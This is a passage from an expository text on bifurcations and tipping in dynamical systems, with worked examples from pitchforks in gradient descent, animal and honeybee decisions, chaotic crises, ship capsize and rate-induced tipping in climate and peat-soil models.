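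L₁ = −mx²/2 + xy + x⁴/4 + x²y²/2

L₂ = −my²/2 − xy + y⁴/4 + x²y²/2

Differentiating L₁ with respect to x and L₂ with respect to y recovers the original rule. The term xy enters the losses with opposite signs, so on this term one learner gains what the other loses. The off-diagonal entries of the joint matrix are −1 and +1, so the matrix is no longer symmetric. When m is negative, the two learners settle at the origin, and when m is positive, the point (x, y) moves around a circle.

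Kuznetsov analyzes a biological example with a predator and its prey. One parameter is the amount of prey at which a predator eats at half its maximum rate. With a prey growth rate of 1, a maximum predator growth rate from eating of 2 and a predator death rate of 1, steady coexistence loses stability when this parameter falls below ⅓. The coefficient l₁ is negative, so the loss is soft. The resulting oscillation requires both species, because prey alone would settle at a constant level and predators alone would die out.

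### Does a circling system keep its goal?

Suppose m = 0.01 in the soft example, so the state circles the origin at a distance of 0.1. Strictly speaking, the effective goal has changed, because the system now converges to the circle. A state put back near the origin moves away again.

Someone who only needs the state to stay within 0.2 of the origin would reasonably disagree. After the bifurcation, every state outside that disc still moves into it, and disturbances are still corrected. By this looser standard, the goal is lost only at m = 0.04, where the circle outgrows the disc and no bifurcation occurs. The point at which the goal is lost therefore can't be determined until a tolerance is stated.

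If we used the average position instead of choosing a tolerance, almost any symmetrical oscillation would count as success. The average is the origin for every circle, including the one after the hard loss, when the state is at a distance of 1 from the origin.

The new attractor also differs from the old one in how the system responds to a push. If a push moves the state off the circle, the state returns to the circle's distance from the origin. But if a push moves the state a quarter of the way round, it stays a quarter of a turn ahead permanently, because the system has no preferred position on the circle.

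The delayed learner and the two competing learners both circle the old target, but only the delayed learner can be described as still having its old goal and pursuing it badly. Its loss still has its minimum at the old target, and its oscillation would die out if the delay were shortened. For the competing learners, when m is positive and y is held at zero, L₁ is lowest at x = ±√m, so the first learner would leave the origin even if the second stayed fixed there.

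## Pitchfork bifurcations and the choice between equivalent goals

In a pitchfork bifurcation, a resting target becomes unstable, as in a Hopf bifurcation, but the system then settles at one of two new resting states, placed symmetrically on either side of the old one. If those states are effective goals, the system acquires one of them even though its rule is symmetric between them.

### One target becomes two

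Suppose that reversing the sign of x in a rule dx/dt = f(x, m) reverses the velocity and changes nothing else. Only odd powers of x can then appear in the rule. This leaves dx/dt = c₁x + c₃x³ + …, which has an equilibrium at x = 0 whatever the coefficients are. Its eigenvalue is c₁, so it loses stability when c₁ rises through zero. If we call c₁ the control parameter m and choose units of x that make c₃ equal to −1, the rule near zero becomes

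dx/dt = mx − x³

(If c₃ is positive, the pitchfork is subcritical and the loss is hard.)

When m is negative, every state goes to 0. When m is positive, 0 is unstable and there are targets at +√m and −√m, each with eigenvalue m − 3m = −2m. For example, at m = 0.04 the targets are at ±0.2 and both have a recovery rate of 0.08. If x(t) is a solution, so is −x(t), so every path to the upper target has a mirror image that leads to the lower one.

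At m = 1 this is the two-well system. Without noise, the sign of the starting state determines which target the system reaches. With symmetric noise, a system that starts at exactly 0 reaches each target half the time.

### What a small bias does

Real systems are rarely exactly symmetric. A constant bias h gives

dx/dt = h + mx − x³

The table follows a system with h = 0.001 as m rises.

| m | Occupied target | Basin boundary | Other target |
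|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.025 | none | none |
| 0 | 0.100 | none | none |
| 0.02 | 0.162 | −0.062 | −0.100 |
| 0.04 | 0.211 | −0.025 | −0.186 |
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.001 | −0.999 |

If m rises slowly and there is little noise, the state never reaches a fork. It follows the values in the second column smoothly upwards, and is well inside the first target's basin by the time another target exists. At m = 0, the bias h shifts the target by the cube root of h, so a bias of a thousandth moves it by a tenth, and a bias of a millionth still moves it by a hundredth.

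The disfavoured target appears through a saddle-node bifurcation. When m is positive, the symmetric part of the rule pushes states just below zero to the left, while the bias pushes them right at speed h. While the strongest leftward push is below h, every state between the old target and the place where the new one will appear moves right. By the earlier formula for the folds, 27h² = 4m³, the two pushes first balance at m = 0.0189, at the single point x = −0.079. As m rises further, that point separates into a stable target and an unstable boundary. The new branch can't split off from the occupied target, because that target's eigenvalue never reaches zero.

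*From Vision to Decision* (2026) uses this sensitivity in robot navigation. The control parameter rises as the robot moves, and near the bifurcation a slight difference between the inputs from two targets biases the robot's choice.

The stronger the noise, the larger the bias h needed to decide the outcome. Suppose m switches suddenly from a negative to a positive value while the state is at 0. Near zero the cubic term is negligible, and solving the remaining linear rule with noise of strength ε shows that the state goes to the upper target with probability Φ(h/√(mε)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m = 1 and ε = 0.0001, a bias of 0.001 raises this probability only from 50% to 54%, while a bias of 0.01 raises it to 84% and one of 0.03 to 99.9%. If m rises slowly instead, a smaller bias is enough.

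A full account of how a pitchfork can be perturbed needs a quadratic term as well as a constant, according to *A Realization Theory for Bio-inspired Collective Decision-Making* (2015). In the rule dx/dt = mx + 0.1x² − x³, zero remains an equilibrium. When m rises just above zero, a small positive push sends the state to a target near 0.1, while a small negative push sends it to one just below zero. The loss of stability is therefore hard in the positive direction and soft in the negative. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) analyses a rule of this kind as a model of how image generators, which start from random noise, commit to one class of output.

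### Animals between two identical targets

In *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021) looked for such a fork in the paths of moving animals. In their model, each group of neurons encodes the direction to one target. Groups with similar directions excite each other, and groups with very different directions inhibit each other. When two targets are far away, the angle between them is small and the animal heads for the midpoint. This angle is the control parameter, and it grows as the animal approaches. Past a critical angle, heading for the midpoint becomes unstable and the animal turns towards one target.

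The researchers tested this in virtual reality, showing two identical black pillars in a white world to 30 tethered fruit flies and 57 desert locusts. Most animals that chose a pillar began by heading between the two, then turned towards one at random. They turned when the pillars were about 110° apart from the animal's viewpoint for flies and 90° for locusts. Poor eyesight can't explain such late turns, since flies can resolve about 8° and locusts about 2°. The team also found no sign that the animals switched their heading back and forth between the pillars before the turn.

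About 30% of the insects went straight to a pillar. The main plots omit these tracks, although the team reports that including all the data does not change its conclusions. To measure the fork, the researchers folded the paths about the midline and fitted a curve that stays at zero up to a critical point and then rises. The curve fit the real paths significantly better than shuffled ones (P < 0.01 in both species). This is good evidence that the paths branch, but shuffled paths are a weak comparison, and folding removes information about whether the animals used both branches equally.

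In the fish experiment, 198 young zebrafish followed two virtual fish swimming side by side. The real fish tended to swim between the virtual fish when the virtual fish were close together, and behind one of them when they were far apart. *Selective decision-making and collective behavior of fish by the motion of visual attention* reproduces some key features of these results with a different model, in which the follower's attention moves between its neighbours. The fish data are therefore stronger evidence for a switch from compromise to choice than for the proposed neural mechanism.

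The same mechanism can also produce a hard switch instead of a soft pitchfork. Gorbonos, Gov and Couzin (2023), in *The Geometrical Structure of Bifurcations During Spatial Decision-Making*, show that when neural noise is low, the compromise and the two choices are all stable over a range of angles, so the switch has hysteresis. At higher noise this range disappears and the switch becomes soft. At still higher noise the animal never chooses.

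### How a swarm breaks a tie

A honeybee swarm looking for a home sends out scouts, which dance to advertise the sites they find. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, studied a signal that ends these dances. A scout butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second, and the dancer stops after enough of these signals.

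The team took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They marked visitors to one box with pink paint and visitors to the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. Once a swarm had chosen and was preparing to leave, the bias disappeared, and dancers received 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from their own. In two other swarms, which were offered only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the decision phase, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes.

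Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analyse a model of why this matters. Let A and B be the fractions of scouts committed to two sites of equal value v, and let u be the uncommitted fraction. Scouts discover each site and recruit for it at rates proportional to v, abandon it at rate 1/v, and stop supporters of the other site at rate σ:

dA/dt = vu + vuA − A/v − σAB

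dB/dt = vu + vuB − B/v − σAB

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the growth of any lead:

d(A − B)/dt = (vu − 1/v)(A − B)

The stop signals cancel out of this equation because both camps lose supporters to them at the same rate, but they still matter because they keep more scouts uncommitted. Once u exceeds 1/v², each camp recruits faster than it loses scouts through abandonment, so the camp that is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. When the camps are evenly split, u reaches this level at σ = 4v³/(v² − 1)², where the pitchfork bifurcation occurs. This threshold is about 3.6 for sites of value 2 and 1.7 for sites of value 3, so a swarm with σ = 2 would stay deadlocked between the poorer pair but choose one of the better pair at random. The deadlock can be useful. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, it lasted until the swarm discovered a third, better site, which it then chose.

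If one site is slightly better, the pitchfork becomes imperfect. When σ is small, the only target favours the better site. Raising σ far enough creates a second target at the worse site through a saddle-node bifurcation. Stronger stop signalling can therefore help the swarm decide but also allow it to choose the worse site.

The experiments establish who stopped whom, but the threshold and the random choice are results of the models, and four swarms are too few to test either.

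### When both choices compute the same output

Pitchforks also occur in learning. Suppose a network has one weight a, its output is a², and gradient descent trains it to produce the number s by reducing the loss (a² − s)²/2. In small steps, the weight follows

da/dt = 2sa − 2a³

This is the pitchfork rule with m = s, run twice as fast. When s is negative, the loss has one minimum, at a = 0, because zero is the closest a² can get to a negative number. When s is positive, the loss has two minima, at a = +√s and a = −√s. At s = 0.25, the weight settles at 0.5 or −0.5, and both give an output of 0.25.

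Writing y = a² for the output gives dy/dt = 2a · da/dt, and so

dy/dt = 4y(s − y)

which has the transcritical form. As s rises through zero, the output changes from staying at zero to matching s, which is a real change in behaviour. But there is no fork in it. The weight has to take one of two signs, and nobody who sees only the output could tell which.

Flint's square-root program minimises almost the same loss, but it outputs the estimate itself, so it behaves differently if it settles on −1.414 instead of 1.414. Whether breaking a symmetry also selects a behaviour therefore depends on how the state produces the output. One can check this by applying the symmetry to the trained system, here by flipping the sign of a, and seeing whether any output changes.

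Larger networks have many symmetries that pass this check. Li, Wu and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, study a network with two artificial neurons learning to imitate another network with two. Both learners first move towards the direction midway between the two target neurons. They then separate, and each specialises in one target. Swapping the learners, together with their output weights, gives a different list of weights and exactly the same function. With ten such neurons, there would be about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements. (Nobody turns a control parameter during this training. The weights approach an unstable equilibrium and leave it, so the separation is not by itself a bifurcation of the training rule.)

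The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) raises the possibility that the minima of a large network's loss form essentially one connected basin once such interchangeable copies are counted as one. If so, many of the apparent choices in training are only relabellings. Trained networks could still behave differently, because two networks with equally low training loss can differ on other inputs.

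The loss may show no sign of the split either. In the a² example, the lowest attainable loss is s²/2 for negative s and 0 for positive s, and the two curves join at s = 0 without a jump or a corner. Similarly, *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold* (2026) reports that when a network's nonlinearity was gradually increased, the loss changed smoothly even as an eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives reached zero at a near-pitchfork.

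### How arbitrary is the outcome?

A goal selected in this way is arbitrary only in its sign, because the rule fixes everything else about it. In the exact pitchfork, this includes the value of m at which the new targets appear, their distance √m from the old one and their recovery rate 2m. The symmetry also makes their basins equal in size. A honeybee swarm facing two identical boxes may pick either, but nothing in the model suggests it will pick a hollow log instead.

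The sign may also be predictable. Sridhar and colleagues cite earlier work in which about a quarter of fruit flies strongly preferred either left or right in a Y-shaped maze. Such a preference acts like h and may explain some of the direct tracks. If half of these flies prefer left and half right, the population looks random even though each fly is predictable. Testing each individual repeatedly, rather than once, would separate bias from noise.

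Even when the rule is symmetric, its outcomes can still differ for others. A robot may be able to pass an obstacle equally well on either side, but its choice matters to a person standing on the left.

Someone who does care about the sign can set it with a small bias if they act early. A bias of 0.001 leaves the system with only one target until m reaches 0.0189. Once the system has settled at +1 with m = 1, a constant bias has to exceed 0.385 in the opposite direction to move it to the negative side.

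## Global bifurcations and boundary crises

In the bifurcations described so far, an eigenvalue at the attractor reaches zero or the imaginary axis. A global bifurcation is a collision between larger structures in state space, and it can destroy an attractor while the rates measured on that attractor stay ordinary. Cycles and chaotic attractors can be destroyed this way because they extend through state space and can collide with distant structures. A stable equilibrium cannot, because it persists as long as its eigenvalues stay away from zero. Its basin can still shrink, however.

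### A cycle that meets a saddle

Consider a ball with position x and velocity y:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = x − x² + (m + x)y

There is a valley at x = 1 and a hump at x = 0, and beyond the hump the ground falls away. The last term adds energy where x is above −m and removes it where x is below −m. At m = −1 the resting state in the valley loses stability in a soft Hopf bifurcation. The resulting cycle grows as m rises, and near m = −0.865 it reaches the equilibrium on top of the hump, which is a saddle. The ball now leaves the top of the hump, crosses the valley and climbs back to the same point, which it takes infinitely long to reach. This path is a homoclinic orbit, and the event is a homoclinic bifurcation. For slightly larger m there is no cycle, and the ball rolls over the hump and does not return.

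Before the collision, the ball slows down each time it passes the saddle. Its distance from the saddle grows like e^(0.657t) as it leaves, so escaping from a small distance d takes about ln(1/d)/0.657 units of time. Each tenfold decrease in d adds 3.5 units to the period, so the period grows slowly but without bound as d approaches zero.

The recovery rate wrongly suggests that the cycle gets safer as it approaches the collision. In a system with two variables, a disturbed state returns to a cycle at a rate equal to minus the average, over one period, of the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix of slopes. Here that sum is m + x. The recovery rate is close to zero just after the Hopf bifurcation, but it tends to 0.865 near the collision because the ball spends almost all its time near x = 0. An observer would see the danger by timing the cycle itself rather than the recovery from small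 pushes.

### A chaotic attractor that touches its basin boundary

On a chaotic attractor, neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially on average but stay within the attractor. The average rate of separation is a Lyapunov exponent, the counterpart of an eigenvalue at a resting state. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1982) investigated why the chaotic region of a simple one-variable rule can suddenly widen or disappear. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1983) attributed such changes to a collision between the attractor and an unstable periodic orbit, and called the collision a crisis. In a boundary crisis, the unstable orbit lies on the boundary of the attractor's basin, and the collision destroys the attractor.

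The logistic map is simple enough to work through by hand. It moves a number x in discrete steps:

x → r x(1 − x)

For r between 1 and 4, a state that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, while a state below 0 or above 1 runs away to minus infinity. The boundary between these two fates consists of the unstable fixed point 0 and the point 1, which lands on 0 at the next step. The largest value the rule can produce is r/4, from x = ½, so the attractor stays at least 1 − r/4 below the upper boundary. This clearance is 0.01 at r = 3.96, 0.0025 at r = 3.99 and zero at r = 4. (For many values of r below 4 the attractor is a periodic cycle instead of a chaotic set, but the bound still holds.)

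Just above r = 4, a state leaves if its next value exceeds 1. The rule can be written as r/4 − r(x − ½)², so this happens when x is within ½√(1 − 4/r) of ½, a gap of width √(1 − 4/r). How often an orbit hits the gap depends on how much time it spends near ½. At r = 4, a typical orbit visits the neighbourhood of x with density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which is 2/π ≈ 0.637 at x = ½. Slightly above 4, orbits that have not yet left follow almost the same density, so the chance of leaving at each step is about 0.637 times the width of the gap.

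| r | Width of gap | Chance of leaving per step | Mean stay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.01 | 0.0499 | 0.0318 | 31 |
| 4.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 314 |

The mean stay is close to π/√(r − 4), so making r − 4 a hundred times smaller makes the stay only ten times longer. The exponent of one half comes from the parabola's rounded top. When the top rises slightly above 1, the width of the part above 1 is proportional to the square root of the rise. If the top were a point where two straight lines met, the width would be proportional to the rise. At r = 4.01 the parabola rises 0.0025 above 1, and orbits stay for 31 steps on average. With a tent-shaped rule that rose by the same amount, they would stay for 401. Scholarpedia's *Crises* gives a power law of this kind for a large class of systems, with an exponent that depends on the unstable orbit in the collision.

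No eigenvalue crosses a stability threshold at this event. In a system with discrete steps, a fixed point changes stability when the slope of the rule there passes 1 or −1. At r = 4 the slopes at the two fixed points, 0 and 0.75, are 4 and −2, and both points are unstable long before the event and remain unstable afterwards. The Lyapunov exponent at r = 4 is ln 2, so neighbouring orbits separate by a factor of 2 per step on average, which is not unusual for a chaotic system.

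### Transients that pass for attractors

After a boundary crisis, orbits from the old basin still approach the region of the old attractor and wander there as before. This is a chaotic transient. Its length depends so sensitively on the starting point that it looks random. The lengths are approximately exponentially distributed, like the waiting times in the noisy two-well system. An experimenter who ran the map at r = 4.0001 for 100 steps would have a 73% chance of seeing no departure.

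When an orbit does leave, it leaves quickly. At r = 4.01, an orbit that lands on 0.5 goes to 1.0025, −0.010, −0.041, −0.170, −0.797 and −5.74. Lowering r back below 4 at that point would restore the attractor, but the orbit would not return to it because the state is now outside its basin.

Over periods shorter than the mean stay, the old target passes the usual tests for an effective goal. The claim that the system has this goal must therefore specify a time horizon here too, even though this rule contains no noise.

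Some transients last so long that the distinction may have no practical importance. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1985), in *Super persistent chaotic transients*, study a rule with an angle θ, which doubles at each step, and a second variable z:

z → αz + z² + 0.04 cos θ

The crisis occurs at α = 0.6, where an unstable fixed point on the attractor meets another on the basin boundary and both disappear. At α = 0.65, about 8% past the crisis, the mean transient still lasts roughly 20 million steps. An orbit can leave only through the narrow opening at θ = 0 where the two points used to be, which takes z many steps to cross. Since the angle doubles each time, every extra step halves the range of starting angles that stay near zero for long enough, and 24 doublings shrink it by a factor of 17 million. The number of steps needed grows like 1/√(α − 0.6), so the mean transient grows exponentially with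 that number, much faster than the power law for the logistic map.

Grebogi and colleagues also argue that bounded noise should lengthen these transients, whereas noise in the two-well system made the state leave its well sooner. They had earlier conjectured that almost all sudden disappearances of chaotic attractors are boundary crises. In the 1985 paper they leave the conjecture open but call boundary crises extremely common.

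### Crises that enlarge the target

A chaotic attractor can also collide with an unstable orbit inside its own basin. In this event, called an interior crisis, the attractor survives but suddenly grows. In the logistic map this happens near r = 3.857, where three narrow bands widen into one. The system still spends long periods in the old region but bursts into the new one at irregular intervals. *Crises* shows an example from a model of light pulses in an optical cavity, in which one variable stays between about −0.25 and 0.65 before the crisis and occasionally bursts out of this range afterwards. *Direct observation of crises of the chaotic attractor in a nonlinear oscillator* reports three interior crises in a physical experiment.

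In systems with a symmetry, two attractors can merge. Scholarpedia describes a particle in a two-well landscape under a periodic force. Below a critical force, the particle moves chaotically in whichever well it started in. Above that force, it spends a long time in one well, jumps to the other, and later jumps back. If the two wells count as different goals, the system alternates between them even though its parameters stay fixed. Someone who watched it only while it was in one well would attribute a single fixed goal to it.

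### What gives no warning, and what does

Tantet, Lucarini and Dijkstra (2017), in *Resonances in a Chaotic Attractor Crisis of the Lorenz Flow*, tested several possible warning signs on the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection in a heated fluid. The control parameter ρ increases with the heating. At ρ ≈ 13.93, two unstable cycles meet a saddle in a homoclinic bifurcation, and a chaotic set forms that does not yet attract. This set becomes an attractor at ρ ≈ 24.06. When ρ is lowered from its usual value of 28, the chaotic attractor touches the two unstable cycles at ρ ≈ 24.06 and disappears, and the state eventually settles at one of two steady states.

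The Lyapunov exponents changed only slightly near the crisis, and none crossed zero. The researchers then measured how fast a cloud of states spreads out and settles into its long-run distribution. They found no slowing in 24 long trajectories on the attractor. But the rate estimated from 6.4 billion short trajectories that started throughout the surrounding space fell towards zero at the crisis. They conclude that a long record of the undisturbed system would give no warning here, but that its recovery from pushes off the attractor might.

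The second conclusion has weaker support than the first. The calculation divided space into 32 million boxes, which blurred the boundaries between basins. Between ρ = 24.06 and 24.74, where the chaotic attractor coexists with two stable steady points, the calculation failed to separate the three. Above 24.74, Tantet and colleagues interpret the slow rates as how fast states leave the neighbourhood of the two steady points, which is different from how fast a pushed state returns to the attractor.

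The phrase "without local warning" is therefore accurate if "local" refers to rates measured on the attractor, but the attractor does get closer to its basin boundary. In the logistic map, the largest possible value of x is 0.990 at r = 3.96 and 0.995 at r = 3.98. Anyone who knew that the boundary was at 1 could extrapolate linearly from these two values to predict the crisis at r = 4. Without that knowledge, a rise of 0.005 would give little warning. The boundary also does not always move smoothly. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1986) show that it can suddenly jump or become fractal, with detail at every scale.

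### The shrinking basin of a ship

In ship design, ignoring the boundary can be fatal. A simple model of a ship rolling in regular waves is

d²x/dt² + b dx/dt + x − x² = F sin ωt

where x is the angle of roll, b is the damping, F is the strength of the waves and ω is their frequency. In still water the upright position is stable and x = 1 is the hump beyond which the ship capsizes. In gentle waves the ship settles into a small regular roll, and the hump becomes a small unstable oscillation.

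The paths that lead into this unstable oscillation form the basin boundary. In stronger waves they cross the paths that lead out of it, and one crossing implies infinitely many more. The boundary becomes fractal, and thin fingers of the capsize region extend into the region that used to be safe. Melnikov's method estimates when the crossings begin by comparing the energy lost to damping with the energy the waves can add along the path that just reaches the hump. For this equation the estimate is F = b sinh(πω)/(5πω²), or 0.063 when b = 0.1 and ω = 0.85. The regular roll can remain stable and recover from small disturbances at an ordinary rate while its basin erodes.

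Thompson and Soliman, in *Fractal Control Boundaries of Driven Oscillators and Their Relevance to Safe Engineering*, consider a system at rest that receives a sudden pulse of forcing. Whether it escapes depends on the strength and frequency of the forcing, and the boundary between survival and failure is fractal. They argue that designers should study safe basins in addition to steady motions, and perhaps instead of them. Naik and Ross (2017) also favour using the basin boundary to predict capsize, because steady-state analysis misses the transient motion that overturns a ship. For irregular seas, Ding, Ott and Grebogi (1994) describe capsize as escape from a chaotic attractor after worsening conditions have destroyed it, and propose a control strategy to prevent capsize.

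These methods need a model, because mapping a basin means trying many starting states, including ones that end in capsize.

### Choosing what to measure

When researchers have only a record of a noisy system, its natural fluctuations may contain the information that was missing from the undisturbed Lorenz system, because noise pushes the state off the attractor. Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, reason that the fluctuations should grow mainly towards the edge state, the unstable state on the basin boundary with which the attractor will collide. In one of their test models, with two variables x and y, the sum x + y lies close to this direction and gave an accurate forecast of the tipping time from data close enough to the event. The difference x − y gave no accurate forecast before noise was likely to tip the system.

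The method searches the data for the direction towards the edge state. It links similar states into a network, defines a random walk between them, and finds the pattern that takes longest to even out. Near a tipping point, this slowest pattern should point towards the edge state.

They applied the method to an ocean model with almost a million variables, in which extra fresh water eventually shuts down the Atlantic's overturning circulation. The model's attractors have small chaotic oscillations even without noise, so its shutdown resembles a boundary crisis more closely than tipping in the test models, whose attractors vanish in saddle-node bifurcations. They ran four simulations of 33,000 years each, with random disturbances at the surface, and reduced the output to 83 variables. Between the first and last simulations, the variance of salinity in the deep North Atlantic increased about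 12-fold, while the variance of a spatial pattern built from the method's leading direction increased 21-fold.

This is good evidence that the warning exists in the model, but it may be hard to find in time. The circulation collapses at a freshwater input of about 0.36 million cubic metres per second. At 0.3472, the slowest pattern was a cooling of the deep ocean that starts in the Southern Ocean and is largely unrelated to the collapse. The pattern linked to the collapse was second slowest at 0.3515 and became the slowest only at 0.3557, about 1% short of the collapse. Lohmann and Gottwald acknowledge that, unless researchers know beforehand what to measure, a reliable warning may come only once noise has a substantial chance of tipping the system.

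## Rate-induced tipping

In rate-induced tipping, the system has a stable attractor at every fixed parameter value, but as the parameter changes, the attractor moves too fast for the state to follow. The critical rate is the lowest rate of parameter change at which this happens. Ashwin and colleagues give an example that can be solved by hand.

### Outrunning the state

The example has one state variable x, a fixed number m and a parameter L that rises:

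dx/dt = (x + L)² − m

When L is fixed, the system has an attractor at x = −L − √m and a basin boundary at x = −L + √m. With m = 1, they are 2 apart and the recovery rate is 2 for every L. Raising L shifts both toward lower x by the same amount and changes nothing else.

Now let L rise at a steady rate r. The variable y = x + L gives the state's position relative to the moving landscape, where the target is always at −1 and the boundary at +1. Since dy/dt = dx/dt + r,

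dy/dt = y² − m + r

This rule has equilibria at y = ±√(m − r) only when r is below m. With m = 1 and r = 0.9, the state settles at y = −0.32, 0.68 behind its target, and then moves at the same speed as the target. With r = 1.1, dy/dt is at least 0.1 everywhere, so y rises past the boundary and keeps increasing.

The critical rate is m because the state moves towards its target at speed m − y², which reaches its maximum of m halfway between the target and the boundary. If the target moves faster than this, the state falls behind wherever it starts. Multiplying the recovery rate by the distance to the boundary would give a critical rate of 4m, which is too high because it assumes that the pull keeps growing with distance, when it actually falls to zero at the boundary.

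In the moving frame, the two equilibria collide in a saddle-node bifurcation at r = m. Ashwin and colleagues warn against confusing this with a bifurcation of the target. The rate r stays constant during the run, and the system loses its ability to track the target. The distinction matters for testing because freezing L changes the results. At r = 0.9, the lagging state recovers from small pushes at a rate of 0.63, and a push of 0.63 is enough to tip it if the drift continues. With L frozen, both values are 2.

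### Speed and distance

Briefly exceeding the critical rate does not cause tipping. For m = 1, the table shows how far L must rise before a state that starts on its target crosses the boundary.

| Rate r | Time to cross the boundary | Rise in L by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| 1.1 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.1 |

If L stops rising before the state crosses the boundary, the state returns to its target. So it recovers from a rise of 5 at rate 1.1 but not at rate 2. As r increases, the rise needed for tipping approaches 2, the distance between the target and the boundary. A rise of less than 2 does not cause tipping at any speed, even as a sudden jump, because the old target position still lies in the new target's basin.

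This suggests that the state can tip only if an earlier position of the target lies outside the basin of a later one. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek, 2015) proves this for systems with one variable. If every basin along the path contains all the earlier target positions, such a system shows end-point tracking, meaning it starts at the old target and settles at the corresponding new one, however far it strays in between. The paper also proves that if the change is slow enough, a system with any number of variables tracks a target that stays stable throughout.

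In the two-well system, a state that tips can settle in the other valley. In the earlier example of smooth drift, λ rose slowly from 0 to 5 and carried the target from 1 to 6. If λ rises at rate r, the position y = x − λ follows dy/dt = y − y³ − r, which is the tilted two-well rule with h = −r. Moving the landscape at speed r therefore has the same effect as tilting it by r, and the critical rate is 0.385. At rate 0.3, the state trails its target by 0.21. At rate 0.5, it crosses the boundary between the valleys after about 5 units of time, when λ is about 2.5. After λ stops at 5, the state settles in the other valley at x = 4, even though the target at x = 6 still exists and is stable.

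A faster change is not always more dangerous. Suppose L in the first example jumps by 4 and then jumps back. If it returns within 0.14 units of time, the state is still inside the original basin and recovers. After a longer delay, the state does not recover. If L instead goes up and back slowly enough, the state tracks it throughout. Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek describe a similar system, in which the target moves out and back while a second target appears. The state reaches the original target after slow or fast changes, but at intermediate rates it reaches the second.

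The critical rate also depends on the path by which disturbed states return to equilibrium, not just on the recovery rate and the size of the basin. In a 2011 paper, Ashwin and colleagues considered a moving equilibrium in two variables, with a recovery rate of 1 and a circular basin of radius 1. If disturbed states return in a straight line, the system can follow a steady drift of up to 0.385. If they spiral in at 5 radians per unit of time, the limit rises to about 3.55, provided that the drift builds up gradually. The rotation keeps changing the direction of the lag, so less of it accumulates in any one direction.

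The same paper finds a critical rate in a simple model of the Earth's temperature, in which ice reflects sunlight. Two parameters describing this reflection change smoothly to new values at a rate set by ρ. The temperature returns to its target when ρ is 0.18 per year, but not when it is 0.19. The middle 80% of the change takes 24.4 years at the first rate and 23.1 years at the second. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replots this example and puts the critical value at about 0.175 instead of 0.185, so the exact threshold is less certain than its existence in the model.

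### The compost bomb

Peat soil contains microbes that feed on carbon and give off heat. O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek (2022), in *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires*, credit Luke and Cox with a simple model of this process, and Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) with explaining why fast warming makes it unstable. The model follows the soil's temperature T and its carbon content C:

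μ dT/dt = −λ(T − Tₐ) + A C R(T)

dC/dt = Π − C R(T)

Here Tₐ is the air temperature, μ is the soil's heat capacity, λ sets how fast heat escapes to the air, and A is the heat released per unit of carbon. Dead plants add carbon at rate Π. The function R(T) is the rate at which microbes consume each unit of carbon, and it rises exponentially with temperature.

At equilibrium, the microbes consume carbon as fast as plants supply it. They therefore produce the same heat, AΠ, in any climate, and the soil stays AΠ/λ warmer than the air. A warmer climate leaves less carbon in the ground. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that, for any fixed air temperature in the realistic range, this equilibrium is stable and attracts every starting state.

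However, the carbon content adjusts much more slowly than the temperature. After rapid warming, the soil still holds the large carbon stock of a colder climate, and the microbes consume it at the faster rate of a warmer one. Suppose that R doubles with every 10 degrees and that the soil is normally 3 degrees warmer than the air. If the air suddenly warms by 12 degrees while the carbon stays the same, heat loss cannot match heat production at any soil temperature, so the soil keeps heating up. With these numbers, this happens for any sudden warming above a limit of just over 11 degrees. If the same warming is spread over a long enough period, the microbes consume the excess carbon before the soil can overheat, and the soil temperature follows the air temperature.

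Real microbes die when the soil gets too hot, so O'Sullivan and colleagues make R fall again above a chosen temperature. The soil then stops heating up and smoulders. In a simulation based on weather records from Cherskii in Siberia, with a die-off temperature of 70°C, one summer heatwave pushes the soil into this hot state for more than a decade, and the soil loses most of its carbon. It then cools and takes more than a century to recover. The researchers propose this mechanism as a main cause of "zombie fires", which seem to go out but smoulder underground through the winter. The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it started any particular fire.

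Tipping occurs in this case even though the geometric condition is not met. Every target's basin contains all possible states, including every earlier target position. The condition is therefore not necessary for tipping in systems with more than one variable. There is also no basin boundary to cross, and O'Sullivan and colleagues find a narrow range of critical rates instead of a single value.

The soil also shows end-point tracking, because it eventually returns to its only target. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) calls such an excursion reversible, and calls tipping irreversible when the system settles at a different target. "Reversible" describes only where the state ends up, so the carbon released in the meantime may still have done damage.

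### When another system sets the rate

Changing a parameter slowly may still expose part of a system to fast change. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) study a slow system whose state acts as the parameter of a faster one. The slow system follows dx/dt = 3x − x³ + λ, and in one set-up λ rises from 0 to 4 at a rate of at most 0.1. When λ passes 2, the lower stable equilibrium vanishes in a saddle-node bifurcation and x jumps from about −1 to 2 or more. It passes x = 1 at a speed of at least 4, which is at least 40 times the maximum rate of λ.

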